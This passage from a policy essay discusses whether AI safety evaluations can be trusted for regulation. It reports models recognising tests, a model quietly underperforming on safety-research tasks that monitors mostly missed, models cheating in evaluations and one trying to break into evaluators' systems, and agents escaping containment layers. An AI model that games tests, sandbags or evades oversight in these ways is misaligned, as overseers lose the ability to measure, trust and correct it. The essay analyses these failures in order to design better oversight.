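The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, reported in December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the model behaved better as a result, but evaluators can't easily rule that out. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

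Models can distort measures of ability too. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some tasks framed as safety research, that the model didn't disclose this, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. UK AISI has caught models cheating in capability evaluations, and it treats its counts as minimum estimates because its monitor may miss some attempts. In one case, staff had accidentally made a cyber test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

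Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but said that the model often suspected it was being tested, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

These problems affect some results more than others. If a model breaks into a well-secured test network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, even if it detected that it was being tested. A low score or good behaviour is much weaker evidence, because the model might act differently elsewhere.

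An example with invented numbers shows how much a test's detection rate matters. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects it in 60 of them but wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless models. Of the 850 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, or about 5%. If models become better at hiding the ability and the test detects only 20 of the 100, then 80 of the 890 that pass are dangerous. That is about 9%, barely below the 10% among all new models. The warnings are still worth having, since 20 of the 110 flagged models, or about 18%, are dangerous.

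A regulator can also become temporarily unable to run its tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during a test. The institute reported the incident in August and was ready to resume most evaluation work around the end of September. A law that makes a release depend on a government test should therefore specify what happens if the government can't run it. Letting the developer release the model anyway would remove the safeguard just when officials had learned that testing was more dangerous than they thought.

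### What weak tests mean for each side

Unreliable tests strengthen the case for company duties. Two-person approval makes a model harder to steal however it performs in tests, and an authority can punish a company for concealing an incident without relying on test scores. Unreliable tests are a bigger problem for approval before release, because officials and customers could believe a dangerous model is safe if it passes a poor test.

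But some company duties depend on how models behave. Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let such monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. An auditor can confirm that a developer monitors every internal agent, but the monitoring may catch less misbehaviour each year even if the developer fully complies.

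Weak tests also leave the regulator unsure which duties are enough. It may not know whether to require defences at RAND's SL3 or SL4, or a wait of 10 or 90 days before internal use. Always choosing the stricter option would be expensive and could delay useful work, including safety research, but the weaker one could leave a very dangerous model badly protected. Supporters of entity-based rules can't settle this by examining companies more closely, because the regulator needs some idea of how much harm a theft would cause to decide how much security to require.

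The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suggested in 2018 that regulators of high-hazard industries track near misses, meaning events that could have led to a disaster. An AI authority could do this by counting the times an agent got past one layer of containment before another stopped it. If the count rose at developers that followed every rule, the rules would probably need tightening. The National Academies caution that such data may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as an enforceable standard. Developers might also report fewer near misses if the authority punished them for high counts.

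For now, the best use of evaluations would be to add duties, not to remove them. Each company would start with fairly strict duties based on its size, and a bad result would lead to stronger security, limits on internal use or a delay to release. This would give developers another reason to avoid bad results, so testing would have to be compulsory, and the authority should choose the evaluators.

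The authority could relax that policy for a test shown to detect hidden abilities. To check a test, researchers would train some models to hide a dangerous ability and mix them with ordinary ones, and evaluators would use the test to try to find them. A test that found 95 out of 100 would deserve far more trust than one that found 20, though abilities that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Developers with harmless models would then have a reason to pay for better tests, since a reliable one could reduce their duties.
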